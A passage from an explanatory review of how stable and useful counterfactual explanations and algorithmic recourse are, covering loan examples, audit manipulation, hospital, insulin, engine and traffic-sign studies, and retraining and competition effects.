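A lender could also tell both applicants about both kinds of loan. Fokkema and colleagues suggest sets of explanations as a way around their theorem, and *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* develops this idea. Its exhaustive method returns every explanation that is at most ε further away than the nearest one. If two refused applicants differ by less than ε/2, each one's nearest explanation is also on the other's list. Moving from one applicant to the other adds less than ε/2 to the distance to the first applicant's nearest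 explanation and reduces the shortest distance to any explanation by less than ε/2, so the difference between the two distances stays below ε.

With a tolerance of £500, applicants who ask for £9,900 and £10,100 each see both options. A small change in the amount requested can still change the options shown at the edge of the tolerance. Someone who asks for £9,760 sees both options, but someone who asks for £9,740 sees only the small loans. This change seems less serious, since the option that disappears is never the nearest one.

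The full list is usually far too long, because it also contains £5,999, £5,998 and so on. The practical version has four steps:

1. Sort the training cases that have the desired decision by their distance from the applicant.
2. Keep the nearest 50 or 1,000, depending on the dataset.
3. Starting with the nearest, drop any case that lies in much the same direction as one already chosen.
4. Move each remaining case back towards the applicant until it is close to the decision boundary.

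The experiments compared this method with DiCE, using neural networks on five datasets and at most five explanations per case. For each test case, the researchers drew three slightly different copies with the same decision and compared the two sets of explanations. They matched each explanation with its closest counterpart in the other set, took the worst match in each direction, and averaged the two. The results for four of the datasets, in straight-line distance, were:

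| Data | Difference between sets, new method | Difference between sets, DiCE | Distance from the case, new method | Distance from the case, DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 1.06 |
| Nitrogen dioxide levels | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Spam emails | 0.21 | 1.75 | 0.38 | 1.87 |
| Online news | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 1.47 |

On the fifth dataset, which concerns credit, the differences among the cases used to choose the settings were 0.35 for the new method and 0.73 for DiCE. The new method was also much faster, taking about 0.02 seconds on the diabetes data compared with 75 seconds for DiCE.

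Some of the new method's advantage comes from producing explanations closer to the original cases. Artelt and colleagues prove that the nearest explanations for two cases can differ by at most twice the difference between the cases plus twice the distance from one case to its explanation. In the loan example, this limit is £8,200 and the actual difference is £8,000. Closer explanations therefore have less room to differ, and the new method's were two to five times closer than DiCE's. When the differences between sets are divided by these distances, the new method does better only on the spam data. On the diabetes data, the ratio is 0.46 for the new method and 0.36 for DiCE. The experiment has no control run with unchanged inputs, which would show how much of the difference comes from randomness in the search.

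The last step also leaves the explanations close to the boundary, and therefore fragile under retraining and noisy execution.

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, object that the diversity method is a heuristic that doesn't guarantee perfect stability and may expose real people's records. Their method, LAPACE, trains a generative model to learn a few typical profiles for each decision. It then draws a path from the applicant to each profile with the desired decision, and the applicant can choose any valid point along these paths. For a given decision, every applicant's paths end at the same few profiles, so the end points are perfectly stable.

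LAPACE resembles the trivial method that recommends one profile to everyone, but it offers several profiles and also shows closer options. Those closer options depend on the applicant's data, so only the most distant options are perfectly stable.

### Cheaper advice for one group

Artelt and colleagues argue that unstable explanations are unfair to individuals. They describe two financially similar applicants, one of whom needs only a slightly higher income, while the other needs a much higher income and has to make further changes. Exact nearest explanations can't differ this much in distance if both applicants have the same options and the lender measures distance in the same way for both. If one applicant is £3,900 from approval and the other differs by £200, the second can reach the same approved profile with a change of at most £4,100. Similar people may get different advice, but the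 distances will be similar. The effort may still differ, for example if one applicant has to borrow less and the other has to put up a house as security. A large gap in distance means that the search missed a closer explanation or minimised something other than distance.

A dishonest lender could exploit a search that misses closer explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model can look fair in an audit while one group can get advice that requires much smaller changes. The auditor compares the average distance between applicants and their explanations for two groups, such as men and women, and finds little difference. But after a small change to the data of one group, the same search finds much closer explanations for its members.

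The researchers demonstrated this for four common search methods, using neural networks trained on German credit data and on data about violent crime in US communities. The change reduced the average distance to the counterfactual by a factor of 1.8 to 20.1, and the manipulated models were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one. In the most extreme case, the average distance was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the other group, and the change reduced the other group's distance to 1.8.

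Equal averages in an audit are weak evidence of equal treatment. Slack and colleagues measured distance from people's original data, so the closer explanations they found had existed all along. The searches missed those explanations because they improve a starting point step by step and can get stuck. But an auditor using a method guaranteed to find the nearest explanation would have noticed the difference in treatment, and the researchers recommend developing such methods.

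Slack and colleagues also tested three defences on the crime data, using the method of Wachter and colleagues. Adding random noise to the starting point of the search reduced the advantage from about 20 times to 1.2 times, but the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75%. Limiting the search to 59 of the 99 features made the manipulation ineffective and hardly affected accuracy, but could rule out useful advice in practice. Using a network with a quarter of the parameters reduced the advantage substantially but lowered accuracy from 80% to 72%. Keeping the auditor's explanation method secret might also help, because the manipulation requires knowing it, though Slack and colleagues point out that audit procedures are often public for good reasons.

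### Does an explanation have to be stable?

*Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) argues that stability matters to the extent that people want an explanation to reflect real patterns in the world. Recorded data are never exact, so an explanation that changes with a tiny measurement error may reflect the error more than the person. An explanation is more credible when several partly independent methods or models lead to it, because it would be wrong only if all of them were wrong.

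Refused applicants are also likely to take an explanation as a justification. Hancox-Li argues that a lender withholds something important if it gives one reason when a hundred others would have served equally well. The lender may also be tempted to choose the reason that looks best. But if someone only wants to know how the model in use reached its decision, an explanation that is true of that model may be enough.

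This argument mainly concerns tools that rank features by importance, and sets of equally accurate models that give different rankings. It is weaker for counterfactual explanations, because several can be true of the same model at once. Two rankings that put different features first seem to conflict, but the lender in the example would approve both £6,000 and £14,000, so at £10,000 the method only switches from one true statement to the other. Fokkema and colleagues say that helping people get a better decision should come before stability, which seems right for advice.

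Hancox-Li still has a point about using explanations for justification. An applicant who hears only about the £6,000 loan may conclude that she asked for too much, while her neighbour, who hears only about the £14,000 loan, may conclude that he asked for too little. Listing both options would correct the misunderstanding. But listing both wouldn't help justify the decision if the gap between £6,000 and £14,000 were an accident of training, because both explanations would then be true of the model but give no information about who repays loans.

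A lender can also state how widely its advice applies. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation stable around the input if the model refuses everyone whose data falls within some range of the applicant's and would approve all of them after the same change. This definition compares the recommended changes, whereas the experiments above compare the resulting profiles. In the loan example, the advice to borrow £3,900 less works for a request of £9,900 but fails for £9,901. Advice to borrow £4,400 less would work for every refused request up to £10,400, so a margin helps here too.

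Günther and colleagues prove that an explanation gives no reliable information about the model's behaviour if it has no such range around either the applicant or the recommended profile. They propose that lenders print the ranges on a card. In their example, which uses a decision tree trained on the South German Credit data, an applicant is advised to open a savings account and save 100 DM. The card also shows that similar applicants get the same advice if they are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have savings below 100 DM. Such ranges are easy to read off a decision tree. For a neural network, a lender would have to search for a range and verify it, and might find one too narrow to be useful. The card would at least show the applicant how narrow it is.

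## What has been tested in medicine, driving and machine control?

Wrong advice about an insulin dose or a failing engine can injure someone. Medical tables such as the Pima diabetes data appear in many robustness experiments, but few studies deal with realistic clinical, driving or maintenance decisions. Of seven such studies from 2023 to 2026, only three test robustness: the experiment on noisy heart recordings mentioned earlier, a student thesis on hospital readmissions, and a verification study that includes traffic signs. Two others apply the recommended change in a simulator and observe the result, but neither tests whether the advice still works if someone follows it imperfectly or the simulator is slightly wrong.

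### Five models for the same patients

In the Leiden University bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Counterfactual Robustness Across Independently Trained Predictive Models*, Emekçi (2026) used records from 130 US hospitals to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days. Emekçi trained five XGBoost models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. For each of 50 patients whom all five models had correctly flagged, DiCE generated three explanations per model, 750 in total. DiCE could change only the length of the hospital stay and the numbers of laboratory tests, procedures and medications.

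| Measure | What it compares | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-model validity | Share of the five models that accept an explanation | 64.8% |
| Feature-set consistency | Overlap between the features that two explanations change | 51.3% |
| Direction consistency | Share of changes to a feature that go in the more common direction | 80.6% |
| Magnitude consistency | Similarity in size of two changes in the same direction | 84.5% |

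The first figure includes the model that produced the explanation. If every explanation worked for that model, the average for the other four was about 56%. 27% of explanations worked for all five. Emekçi screened 121 patients to find 50 for whom DiCE returned all 15 explanations, so the results leave out more than half of the patients screened.

Emekçi concludes that the models disagree mainly about which features to change, and agree much better on the direction and size of the changes. The scores are weak evidence for this, because the direction and size scores would be fairly high even if the changes were random. If explanations change a feature in random directions, the direction score averages 75% with three explanations and 60% with 15. Two random sizes within the permitted range get an average size score of 67%, and if no change exceeds a fifth of that range, the size score can't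 fall below 80%.

### False reassurance and false alarms

Emekçi tested only patients who returned to hospital, whom a clinician can't identify in advance. In the thesis's comparison of model types, only 18.8% of the patients XGBoost flagged came back within 30 days, and the model missed 41% of those who did. Together with its accuracy of 66.9%, these figures imply that about 7% of unflagged patients returned. At best, then, reversing the prediction moves a patient from a group with a 19% risk of returning to one with a 7% risk.

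Suppose a follow-up visit costs $200 and would prevent a readmission costing $2,000. The visit is worthwhile if the risk of readmission is above 10%, which is true of the average flagged patient but not of the average unflagged one. If the hospital follows an explanation and orders fewer laboratory tests, the prediction may change to low risk and the hospital may cancel the visit, although the patient is as ill as before. The hospital then saves $200 but loses $376 on average, and the patient is worse off. This false reassurance does more harm than a false alarm, which would waste only the $200 spent on the visit.

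A precaution is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the cost of the harm it prevents. For a truck that might lose its brakes on a motorway, that threshold could be far below 10%. Validity does not reflect these costs. It also falls by the same amount whether a changed model wrongly rejects good advice or rightly rejects bad advice, although in a hospital the rejection of bad advice could be a useful warning.

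### Insulin advice in a simulator

In *GlyTwin* (2025), Arefeen, Khamesian and colleagues explain predictions of high blood sugar after meals. They collected about 26 days of data from each of 50 people with type 1 diabetes who used insulin pumps and glucose sensors. The data included 2,672 usable meals. A neural network predicts whether blood sugar will be high or normal after a meal. The explanation can change the amount of carbohydrate, the insulin dose, the time between the dose and the meal, and blood sugar at the start of the meal. For example, a suggested change might be 2 more units of insulin, or 1 more unit and a wait until blood sugar falls to 130 mg/dL.

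At each step, the search changes one feature by a fixed amount, such as 5 grams of carbohydrate or half a unit of insulin. It chooses the feature based on its effect on the prediction and the preferences of the patient and physician. The search normally stops when the predicted probability of normal blood sugar reaches 60%.

Arefeen and colleagues checked the advice in three ways. They asked a second classifier, an XGBoost model with an accuracy of 80%, which amounts to a small test of model multiplicity. They compared each changed meal with the seven most similar past meals, whose outcomes pointed to normal blood sugar for 87.3% of GlyTwin's advice and 83.1% of DiCE's. They also ran the advice in LoopInsighT1, a simulator that calculates how the body absorbs carbohydrate and insulin, and counted it as successful if blood sugar stayed within the target range:

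| Method | Accepted by second classifier | Successful in simulator |
|---|---|---|
| GlyTwin | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| DiCE | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| NICE | 78.5% | 83.8% |
| CFNOW | 70.2% | 76.9% |
| Optbinning | 20.0% | 43.8% |

The test covered 130 meals with high blood sugar, so GlyTwin's lead over DiCE in the simulator amounts to five meals. The researchers set aside only seven people for testing. GlyTwin's advice passed the second classifier for 48% of the 27 meals in the 40–47 age group but for all meals in the 48–63 group. With so few people, this difference may reflect one or two individuals rather than age.

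The simulator calculates what the insulin and food would do, whereas a classifier can only compare the changed meal with patterns in its training data. However, Arefeen and colleagues report no simulator run of the original meals. CFNOW mainly changed HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. Nobody can change their HbA1c just before a meal, and it seems unlikely to affect the result of a single simulated meal, yet 77% of CFNOW's advice succeeded. Many of the original meals might therefore also have kept blood sugar within the range in the simulator, in which case the 90% overstates the benefit of the advice.

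A safety margin can also be harmful when the change involves insulin. An applicant who earns far more than the lender requires is still approved, but someone who takes far more insulin than necessary can lose consciousness. The GlyTwin network has only two classes, high and normal, so it can't predict low blood sugar. Raising the required probability from 50% to 75% increased acceptance by the second classifier to about 90%, but it also made the changes to the meals larger. The second classifier has the same two classes, so this result doesn't show whether the extra margin led to overdoses.

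Blood sugar is too low below 70 mg/dL and too high above 180. Suppose the errors in predicting the level after a meal follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30. Even with advice designed to bring the level to 125, the middle of the range, it would fall outside the range about 7% of the time. Aiming lower would increase the risk of blood sugar falling too low, so reducing these misses requires better predictions rather than a larger margin from the upper limit.

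The simulator would at least detect low blood sugar, but other risks remain. Arefeen and colleagues note that GlyTwin ignores insulin still active from earlier doses, that they had to estimate mealtimes from later glucose peaks, and that neither check accounts for whether people follow the advice. They haven't tested GlyTwin on patients, and plan to have clinicians review its recommendations for past cases before a supervised pilot.

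### Controllers that act again and again

A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Dong, Zhang and Feng ask what such a controller could have done differently. They test one controller that doses insulin in the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes and another that lands a spacecraft in Lunar Lander, a standard test environment. Each explanation is a sequence of 20 actions (one hour of insulin dosing) that starts from the same state as the original sequence and earns more reward.

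The search trains a new controller to maximise

G(τ′) − λ · D,

where G(τ′) is the total reward of the new sequence τ′ and λ is the weight given to the difference D from the original actions. For a single action such as an insulin dose,

D = Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ),

where aᵢ is an original dose, a′ᵢ its replacement and δ a small number that prevents division by zero. D measures relative change, so doubling a tiny dose counts about as much as doubling a large one, although the medical risks differ greatly.

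Dong and colleagues generated ten alternatives for each of 12 test sequences in Lunar Lander and counted a success if at least one alternative earned more reward than the original. They succeeded for 81% of sequences, compared with 61% when they reran the original controller.

The 61% shows how much luck can contribute, because the simulator has random elements and the same controller can do better on a second attempt. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 9% chance would be enough to produce at least one success in ten attempts 61% of the time, and about 15% would be enough for the 81%. An explanation that works once in ten attempts may help an engineer understand the controller, but it would be dangerous as an instruction. Comparing the average reward of each new controller over many runs would be more informative.

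Physical or medical rules can also make improvement harder. Dong and colleagues tested a version that had to switch off the engines whenever the spacecraft's sideways speed was low. It found a better sequence only 31% of the time, though the comparison is a little unfair because the original controller didn't have to obey that rule. In the diabetes simulator, they tried a rule that fixed the dose at 0.03 units per step whenever blood sugar was below 100 mg/dL. Compared with rerunning the original controller, the gain in reward outweighed the extra change in doses in 52% of sequences with this rule and 67% without it. These figures are for one simulated patient and 18 test sequences.

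### When the simulator is wrong

Advice that works in a simulator may fail in a person if the simulator reacts too strongly or too weakly. *Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild* (2020) compares several models' forecasts for invented schedules of meals and insulin. A simulator with fixed settings predicted that blood sugar would fall to zero within three to four hours, even with only slow background insulin, and rise above 300 mg/dL after a meal. Such a simulator could make a suitable dose look lethal or suggest that an ordinary meal needs a large amount of insulin.

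If a model trained only on records replaces the simulator, it might learn that insulin raises blood sugar, because people with diabetes usually take insulin when they eat. The equations in a simulator rule out this mistake, even if their numbers are wrong for a particular patient. *Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild* also describes DTD-Sim, which combines the two approaches and whose forecasts correctly rose after meals and fell after insulin.

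LoopInsighT1 also uses the UVA/Padova model, so the studies by Arefeen and colleagues and Dong and colleagues could share the same errors. Researchers could test for this by keeping the advice fixed and rerunning the simulation with insulin sensitivity, say, 20% higher and 20% lower, or with a dose that arrives ten minutes late. Dong and colleagues used several simulated patients and, for the spacecraft, several strengths of gravity. But they used these for training and for separate evaluations, not to check whether one explanation still holds when the patient or the gravity changes.

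### Engines and trucks

In maintenance, the reader is usually an engineer who needs to know what to repair or how to keep a machine running. A list of different explanations, which the previous section described as a way to make advice more stable, can be a drawback for this reader. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) points out that engineers can't tell which part to replace when the explanations name many different ones, and that an explanation is useless if the machine can't reach the state it describes.

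Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues (2026), in *SurvCF(t)*, try to respect these limits when they explain predictions of a machine's remaining life. Their input is a series of sensor readings rather than a single row. The method changes only the last 20 readings, leaves readings outside the operator's control alone, keeps values within the range seen in training and penalises sudden jumps. It then tries to raise the predicted remaining life by a chosen percentage. The researchers tested it on two sets of simulated aircraft engines, NASA's C-MAPSS and the newer N-CMAPSS, and on real Scania trucks. The table shows how often the prediction reached the target, and how often a separate check found the changed readings plausible:

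| Data | Target +5% | Target +20% | Target +50% | Plausible at +5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-MAPSS engines | 73% | 53% | 60% | 27% |
| N-CMAPSS engines | 92% | 77% | 0% | 77% |
| Scania trucks | 38% | 18% | 15% | 95% |

The means and standard deviations in the paper are consistent with samples of 15 C-MAPSS engines, 13 N-CMAPSS engines and 66 trucks. For target increases in predicted life of up to 20%, the method did much worse on the real trucks than on either set of simulated engines. Plausibility is above 77% throughout according to the paper's conclusion, but 20% to 53% in its C-MAPSS table. The C-MAPSS results also show that the search misses some answers. Any change that adds 50% to an engine's predicted life also meets the 20% target, yet the search reached the 50% target more often.

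All these figures concern predicted life. The engine data came from a simulator, but Karazian and colleagues didn't run it again with the changed settings. They also didn't test whether the advice still holds after the model is retrained or when it is followed imperfectly. The last 20 readings have already happened, so an operator can only imitate the recommended pattern from now on, while the machine continues to wear. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* criticises evaluations in this field for ignoring the order of events, and concludes that good scores on the usual measures don't make an explanation useful.

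A longer predicted life can also come with a higher risk of immediate breakdown. The model estimates remaining life by adding the probabilities that the truck is still working at the start of each future period. Suppose these are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 2.5 periods. Changing them to 1, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.5 raises the total to 3, which meets a target of +20%, but the chance of a breakdown in the first period rises from 10% to 15%. If the truck only has to get back to the workshop, the original plan is safer. An explanation for this purpose should aim for a high probability of completing the next trip instead of a longer average life.

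### Road scenes and traffic signs

A counterfactual explanation for a self-driving car might show how a street scene would have to differ for the car to keep going instead of stopping. Passengers can't change a red light to green, so the explanation mainly helps engineers find out what the model responds to. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes two ways to produce images of these changed scenes. STEEX changes the style of a scene but keeps its layout, while OCTET can also move objects. *SAFE* (2023) edits photographs from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection, changing the parts that matter most to the model's decision. It compares methods by validity and sparsity, not robustness. These methods show the model the changed image but don't drive a car through the changed scene.

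Robustness is also harder to measure for images than for tables. Moving a traffic sign a few pixels changes many pixel values but not the meaning of the image. Sahatova and colleagues therefore measure structural similarity as well as pixel distance. They left STEEX out of their robustness tests, saying it needs training images in which every region has a label. The handwritten digits they used are a poor substitute for road scenes.

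Formal verification has come closer to a safety test. Leofante and Lomuscio (2023), in *Towards Robust Contrastive Explanations for Human-Neural Multi-Agent Systems*, consider teams of people and neural networks that work towards a common goal. They call an explanation x′ robust up to size δ if the network f gives the same decision for every nearby input z:

f(z) = f(x′) for all z with ‖z − x′‖∞ ≤ δ.

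The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest change in any single feature, so all features may deviate by up to δ at once. A verification program either proves that the condition holds or returns an input that breaks it. To find the largest safe δ, Leofante and Lomuscio repeatedly halve the range of possible values. If the proof succeeds at 0.04 and fails at 0.08, they try 0.06 next. Each proof can take very long for a large network, because the problem is coNP-complete and no known method solves all such problems quickly.

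They first applied this to the HELOC credit data. Most explanations from an ordinary method failed for larger values of δ, and even the explanations generated with a guarantee were robust only to small deviations on average. The paper gives no percentages.

The traffic-sign test used real photographs from a German collection and a different kind of explanation, called semi-factual. This describes a change that leaves the decision the same, such as "even if the picture were darker, the network would still recognise this sign". The user chooses a range of brightness and contrast, and the program tries to prove that the decision stays the same across that range. If the proof succeeds, the user can move two sliders to view examples. If it fails, the user sees conditions under which the network misreads the sign.

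Such a proof covers every combination of brightness and contrast in the range, including those that random sampling might miss. It applies only to that one photograph and doesn't cover rain, dirt or a sticker on the sign. But the user can choose the range to suit the danger, for example by requiring a much wider range for a stop sign than for a parking sign.

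## Does robust advice help the people who follow it?

A robustness score describes how models respond to a recommended profile. An applicant may be unable to reach that profile, or may work hard to reach it without becoming any more likely to repay the loan. In the loan example, the interval method could certify advice to earn £58,500 but not advice to earn £55,000. An applicant who can't earn more than £56,000 can't follow the certified advice, while the £55,000 advice, though fragile, gives her a chance of getting the loan.

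### Can the person make the change?

Most experiments still use distance to approximate effort. *RecourseBench*, from June 2026, measures this effort as the straight-line distance between a person's current profile and the recommended one, and plausibility as the distance to the nearest training cases. Methods can rule out changes to features such as birthplace for everyone, but other features are fixed only for some people. A pensioner may have no way to raise her income, while an employee may be about to get a promotion.

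Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, tested how much such personal limits matter. They used simulated loan data with seven features, of which people could in principle change four: income, savings, and the duration and amount of the loan. For each person, they then picked at random which of the four he or she could really change. One method searched a grid of possible actions with full knowledge of the causal equations, and returned only plausible profiles, meaning profiles at least as common in the data as the person's current one. The other was a neural network that merely preferred plausible profiles:

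| Features the person can change | Grid search: valid and plausible | Neural network: valid | Neural network: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.9% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 99.5% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99.1% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

With two changeable features, the neural network had a validity of 99.1%, but fewer than half of its recommended profiles were plausible. The average distance hardly changed, rising from 0.057 to 0.077 for the grid search. This offers limited reassurance because the average covers only valid advice, and the people it leaves out probably needed the largest changes.

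Budde and colleagues drew the limits at random because they had no data on real limits. Real ones probably cluster, since someone who can't raise her income will usually find it hard to save more. Their plausibility test is also stricter for some people than for others. It can reject an attainable profile for someone whose current profile is very common, just because the new one is slightly rarer, while someone with an odd profile passes easily. A robustness margin would presumably lower the shares in the table further, because people with few options would have to make the extra change in the same one or two features.

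Even when two people can change the same features, the effort may differ. ROAR's learned costs contain no information about real effort, because Upadhyay and colleagues simulated the comparisons used to learn them. If real people found income harder to change than the loan amount in three out of four comparisons, a standard statistical model (Bradley–Terry) would give income three times the weight. But if half of the applicants always find income harder and the other half always find the loan harder, pooling their answers gives the two features equal weights, which match nobody's actual effort. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) describes a method that avoids this by asking each user a few questions.

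In a small experiment in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), annotators judged advice while imagining themselves as each of 100 invented users, who had stated preferences and profiles based on the Adult table. By majority vote of three annotators, 60% of the advice from the paper's own method was reasonable, compared with 33% for the method of Ustun and colleagues. None of the annotators had to carry out the advice.

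### Does the outcome improve, or only the prediction?

A model can use anything correlated with the outcome, including the outcome's own effects. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid and turns those visitors away. Vaccination lowers the risk of infection, and infection causes coughing, so both features help the prediction. A visitor who takes cough drops may get in, but is as infectious as before. Adding a safety margin to the advice could make matters worse, because visitors who followed it would suppress their symptoms more thoroughly.

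König and colleagues call a change in the model's decision acceptance and a change in the real outcome improvement. Advice that achieves only acceptance helps people to game the model. Their method looks for the cheapest action that is likely to bring improvement:

minimise cost(a) over all actions a, subject to P(Y = 1 after a, given x) ≥ γ.

Here x is the person's current data, Y = 1 is the good outcome (in the example, no infection), and γ is the required probability. Cough drops can't raise the probability of the good outcome, so the method never recommends them.

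Acceptance then follows if the model's scores are accurate. Suppose the average score of people who take the action equals γ, and the model accepts scores above a threshold t. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most t. If η is the share of people whom the model accepts, the average score can't exceed η + (1 − η) · t, so

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

When t = 0.5, a 95% improvement probability guarantees acceptance for at least 90% of people, but a 75% probability guarantees it for only half.

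To test the method, König and colleagues wrote four causal models and simulated 200 people in each of ten runs. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate who would really have improved. In three of the models, people could easily game the prediction, and almost nobody who followed ordinary explanations improved. The same was true of a causal method that accounts for links between features but ignores the outcome. In one of these models, which concerned programming skill, the ordinary methods' advice to applicants was only to polish their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for example by adding more commits (saved changes). The improvement-focused method's advice was to get a degree or gain experience.

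In the fourth model, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so nobody could game it. The causal method still led to improvement only about half the time, because it aimed for a predicted probability of 0.5, which, if accurate, means an even chance of a good outcome. Advice that stops at the decision boundary is therefore weak even when it changes features that cause the outcome.

König and colleagues also checked the advice against other models of similar accuracy. These models were more likely to accept people who had followed the improvement-focused advice, and unlikely to accept those who had followed the ordinary advice. The researchers attribute this to changing causes, but part of it may be a larger margin, since their method aimed for improvement probabilities of 75% to 95%, while the other two only needed to get past the threshold. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.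 The improvement-focused advice also took more effort to follow, and the methods used correct causal knowledge, which a real lender rarely has.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, show in a linear model why a search drifts towards gaming. Suppose the features don't affect one another, and changing feature j by an amount a costs cⱼ · a². The action that gives the best balance between a higher score and a lower cost is

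aⱼ = κ · wⱼ / (2 · cⱼ),

where wⱼ is the model's weight for the feature and κ sets how strongly people respond. The feature's real effect on repayment doesn't appear in the formula. Their example of gaming is to open dummy credit card accounts. If the accounts have the same weight as income but cost a tenth as much to change, the formula recommends a change ten times as large in the accounts. After retraining, the advice stops working, as in the earlier example of the savings accounts. Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated retraining eventually settles on a stable model, but only if people's responses are weak enough.

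### What if many people follow the advice?

In most of the retraining tests described earlier, nobody in the new training data had followed the advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* gives an example of what can happen when people do. Patients in a closed psychiatric facility apply to spend a day outside, and the model approves them if two scores add up to at least 0. One score measures the patient's long-term safety, and the other comes from a quick examination of the patient's mood that day.

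Suppose the advice tells refused patients to answer the examination questions differently, so that they all reach a total of exactly 0. Their new answers contain no information about how safe the patients are, so a refitted model can use only the long-term score. It refuses everyone whose long-term score is below 0, which is about 80% of the patients who followed the advice, given the distributions in the example.

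The same paper reports an experiment with a causal model fitted to real data on college grades. After the researchers refitted the prediction model on data that included people who had followed the advice, acceptance fell by nearly 80% for ordinary explanations and didn't change for improvement-focused ones. Because the researchers had deliberately made gaming easier than improvement, the result shows how badly advice can fail when it encourages gaming, but not how often real advice encourages it.

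Advice to change a cause can also stop working when many people follow it. In another of the paper's examples, 55% of job applicants with a degree are qualified, so the model accepts everyone with a degree. It rejects applicants who have neither a degree nor any activity on GitHub, none of whom is qualified. If these rejected applicants all get degrees, only 18% become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the share of graduates who are qualified falls to 43%. The refitted model then rejects every graduate, including those who had a degree from the start. A method that estimated each applicant's own chance of becoming qualified would have detected the 18% success rate and recommended something else.

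The decision boundary can also move in the applicants' favour. *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues, 2023) simulated 50 rounds of advice on four synthetic and three real datasets. In each round, 5% of the refused cases followed the advice, and the researchers labelled those who followed valid advice as good cases and retrained the model. These new good cases lay close to the old boundary, so they could pull it towards the refused side and leave later applicants with less to change.

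This hurts the lender, which ends up accepting people who are less likely to repay. On data about credit card defaults, the model's F-score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell by more than 10 percentage points on average. On one simulated dataset, the final model classified nearly a quarter of the cases differently from the original in some settings. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that a lender facing such losses might stop giving advice. Asking people to go further past the boundary reduced the drift on simulated data, but the benefit was less clear on real data.

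The two papers find opposite movements because their labels differ. In the psychiatric example, the refitted model is fitted to actual outcomes, whereas Altmeyer and colleagues assume improvement. A real lender might see both movements in turn, first approving more and more people and then tightening its rule when some of them fail to repay.

### More applicants than places

If places are limited, advice can fail even though the scoring model never changes. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated 100 applicants who compete for 10 places in each of 50 rounds. The ten with the highest scores get a place and leave. The others learn what would bring them up to the lowest successful score, and between 8 and 12 newcomers join before the next round. The researchers ran each setting 20 times and measured

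reliability = (people who reached the recommended score and got a place) / (people who reached the recommended score).

When applicants followed the advice exactly, reliability tended to fall over time in every setting. It was close to zero when roughly half or more of the refused applicants acted in each round and about nine or more newcomers arrived. This is largely because there are too few places. After the first round there are 90 refused applicants. If half of them reach the recommended score, 45 people will expect to get one of 10 places, so at most 22% of them can succeed, even if no newcomer scores higher.

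When applicants could also overshoot or fall short, and only 8 or 9 newcomers arrived per round, the required score sometimes dropped over time. In those cases the advice worked, but people did more than they needed to. Fonseca and colleagues trained the scoring model on random labels, so their simulation isolates the effect of competition and can't show whether the best applicants win.

A safety margin offers little protection here. It helps one applicant who aims higher than the others, but if all 45 aim higher, the required score rises too, because there are still only 10 places.

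In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) tested the effect of telling people to aim above the current required score. In the main experiments, an institution accepts the top 40% of applicants and recalculates the required score after people have acted. When everyone was told to reach the old score, they put in effort but their acceptance rate barely rose. Higher targets worked better if people could make large enough changes. On Californian census data, with targets tailored to each person, increasing the largest allowed change from 0.25 to 1.5 (in straight-line distance) raised the acceptance rate among initially refused people from 9.6% to 51.4%, and the average effort from 0.05 to 1.11. With the larger limit, giving everyone the same target achieved about the same acceptance rate with an average effort of only 0.61.

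That 51.4% is less impressive when the number of places is fixed. Suppose an institution has 40 places for 100 applicants and at first refuses 60. If 31 of those 60 now get in, only 9 places remain for the 40 people who would have been accepted without the advice. Jabbari measures validity only among those refused at first, so the score doesn't include the 31 people who lose their places. Giving the advice may still be worthwhile if the newly accepted people have really become better qualified, but if they have gamed the model, it just replaces good applicants with worse ones.

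A method can also advise one group more often than another. On the Adult table, Jabbari's method recommended action to 84% of the eligible men but only 67% of the eligible women, and the men's acceptance rate rose twice as much as the women's.

### Do people understand the advice and act on it?

By 2021, researchers had proposed at least 100 methods for generating counterfactual explanations but had tested no more than a quarter of them on users. Only seven of the papers compared one method with another in a user study. Jiang and colleagues found no user experiments in any of the robustness studies they surveyed in 2024.

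Good user studies are hard to design. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* notes that they need a realistic situation in which people feel that a machine has treated them unfairly in a decision about their own lives. A volunteer who only imagines being refused a loan loses nothing if the advice fails and has no reason to spend a year following it.

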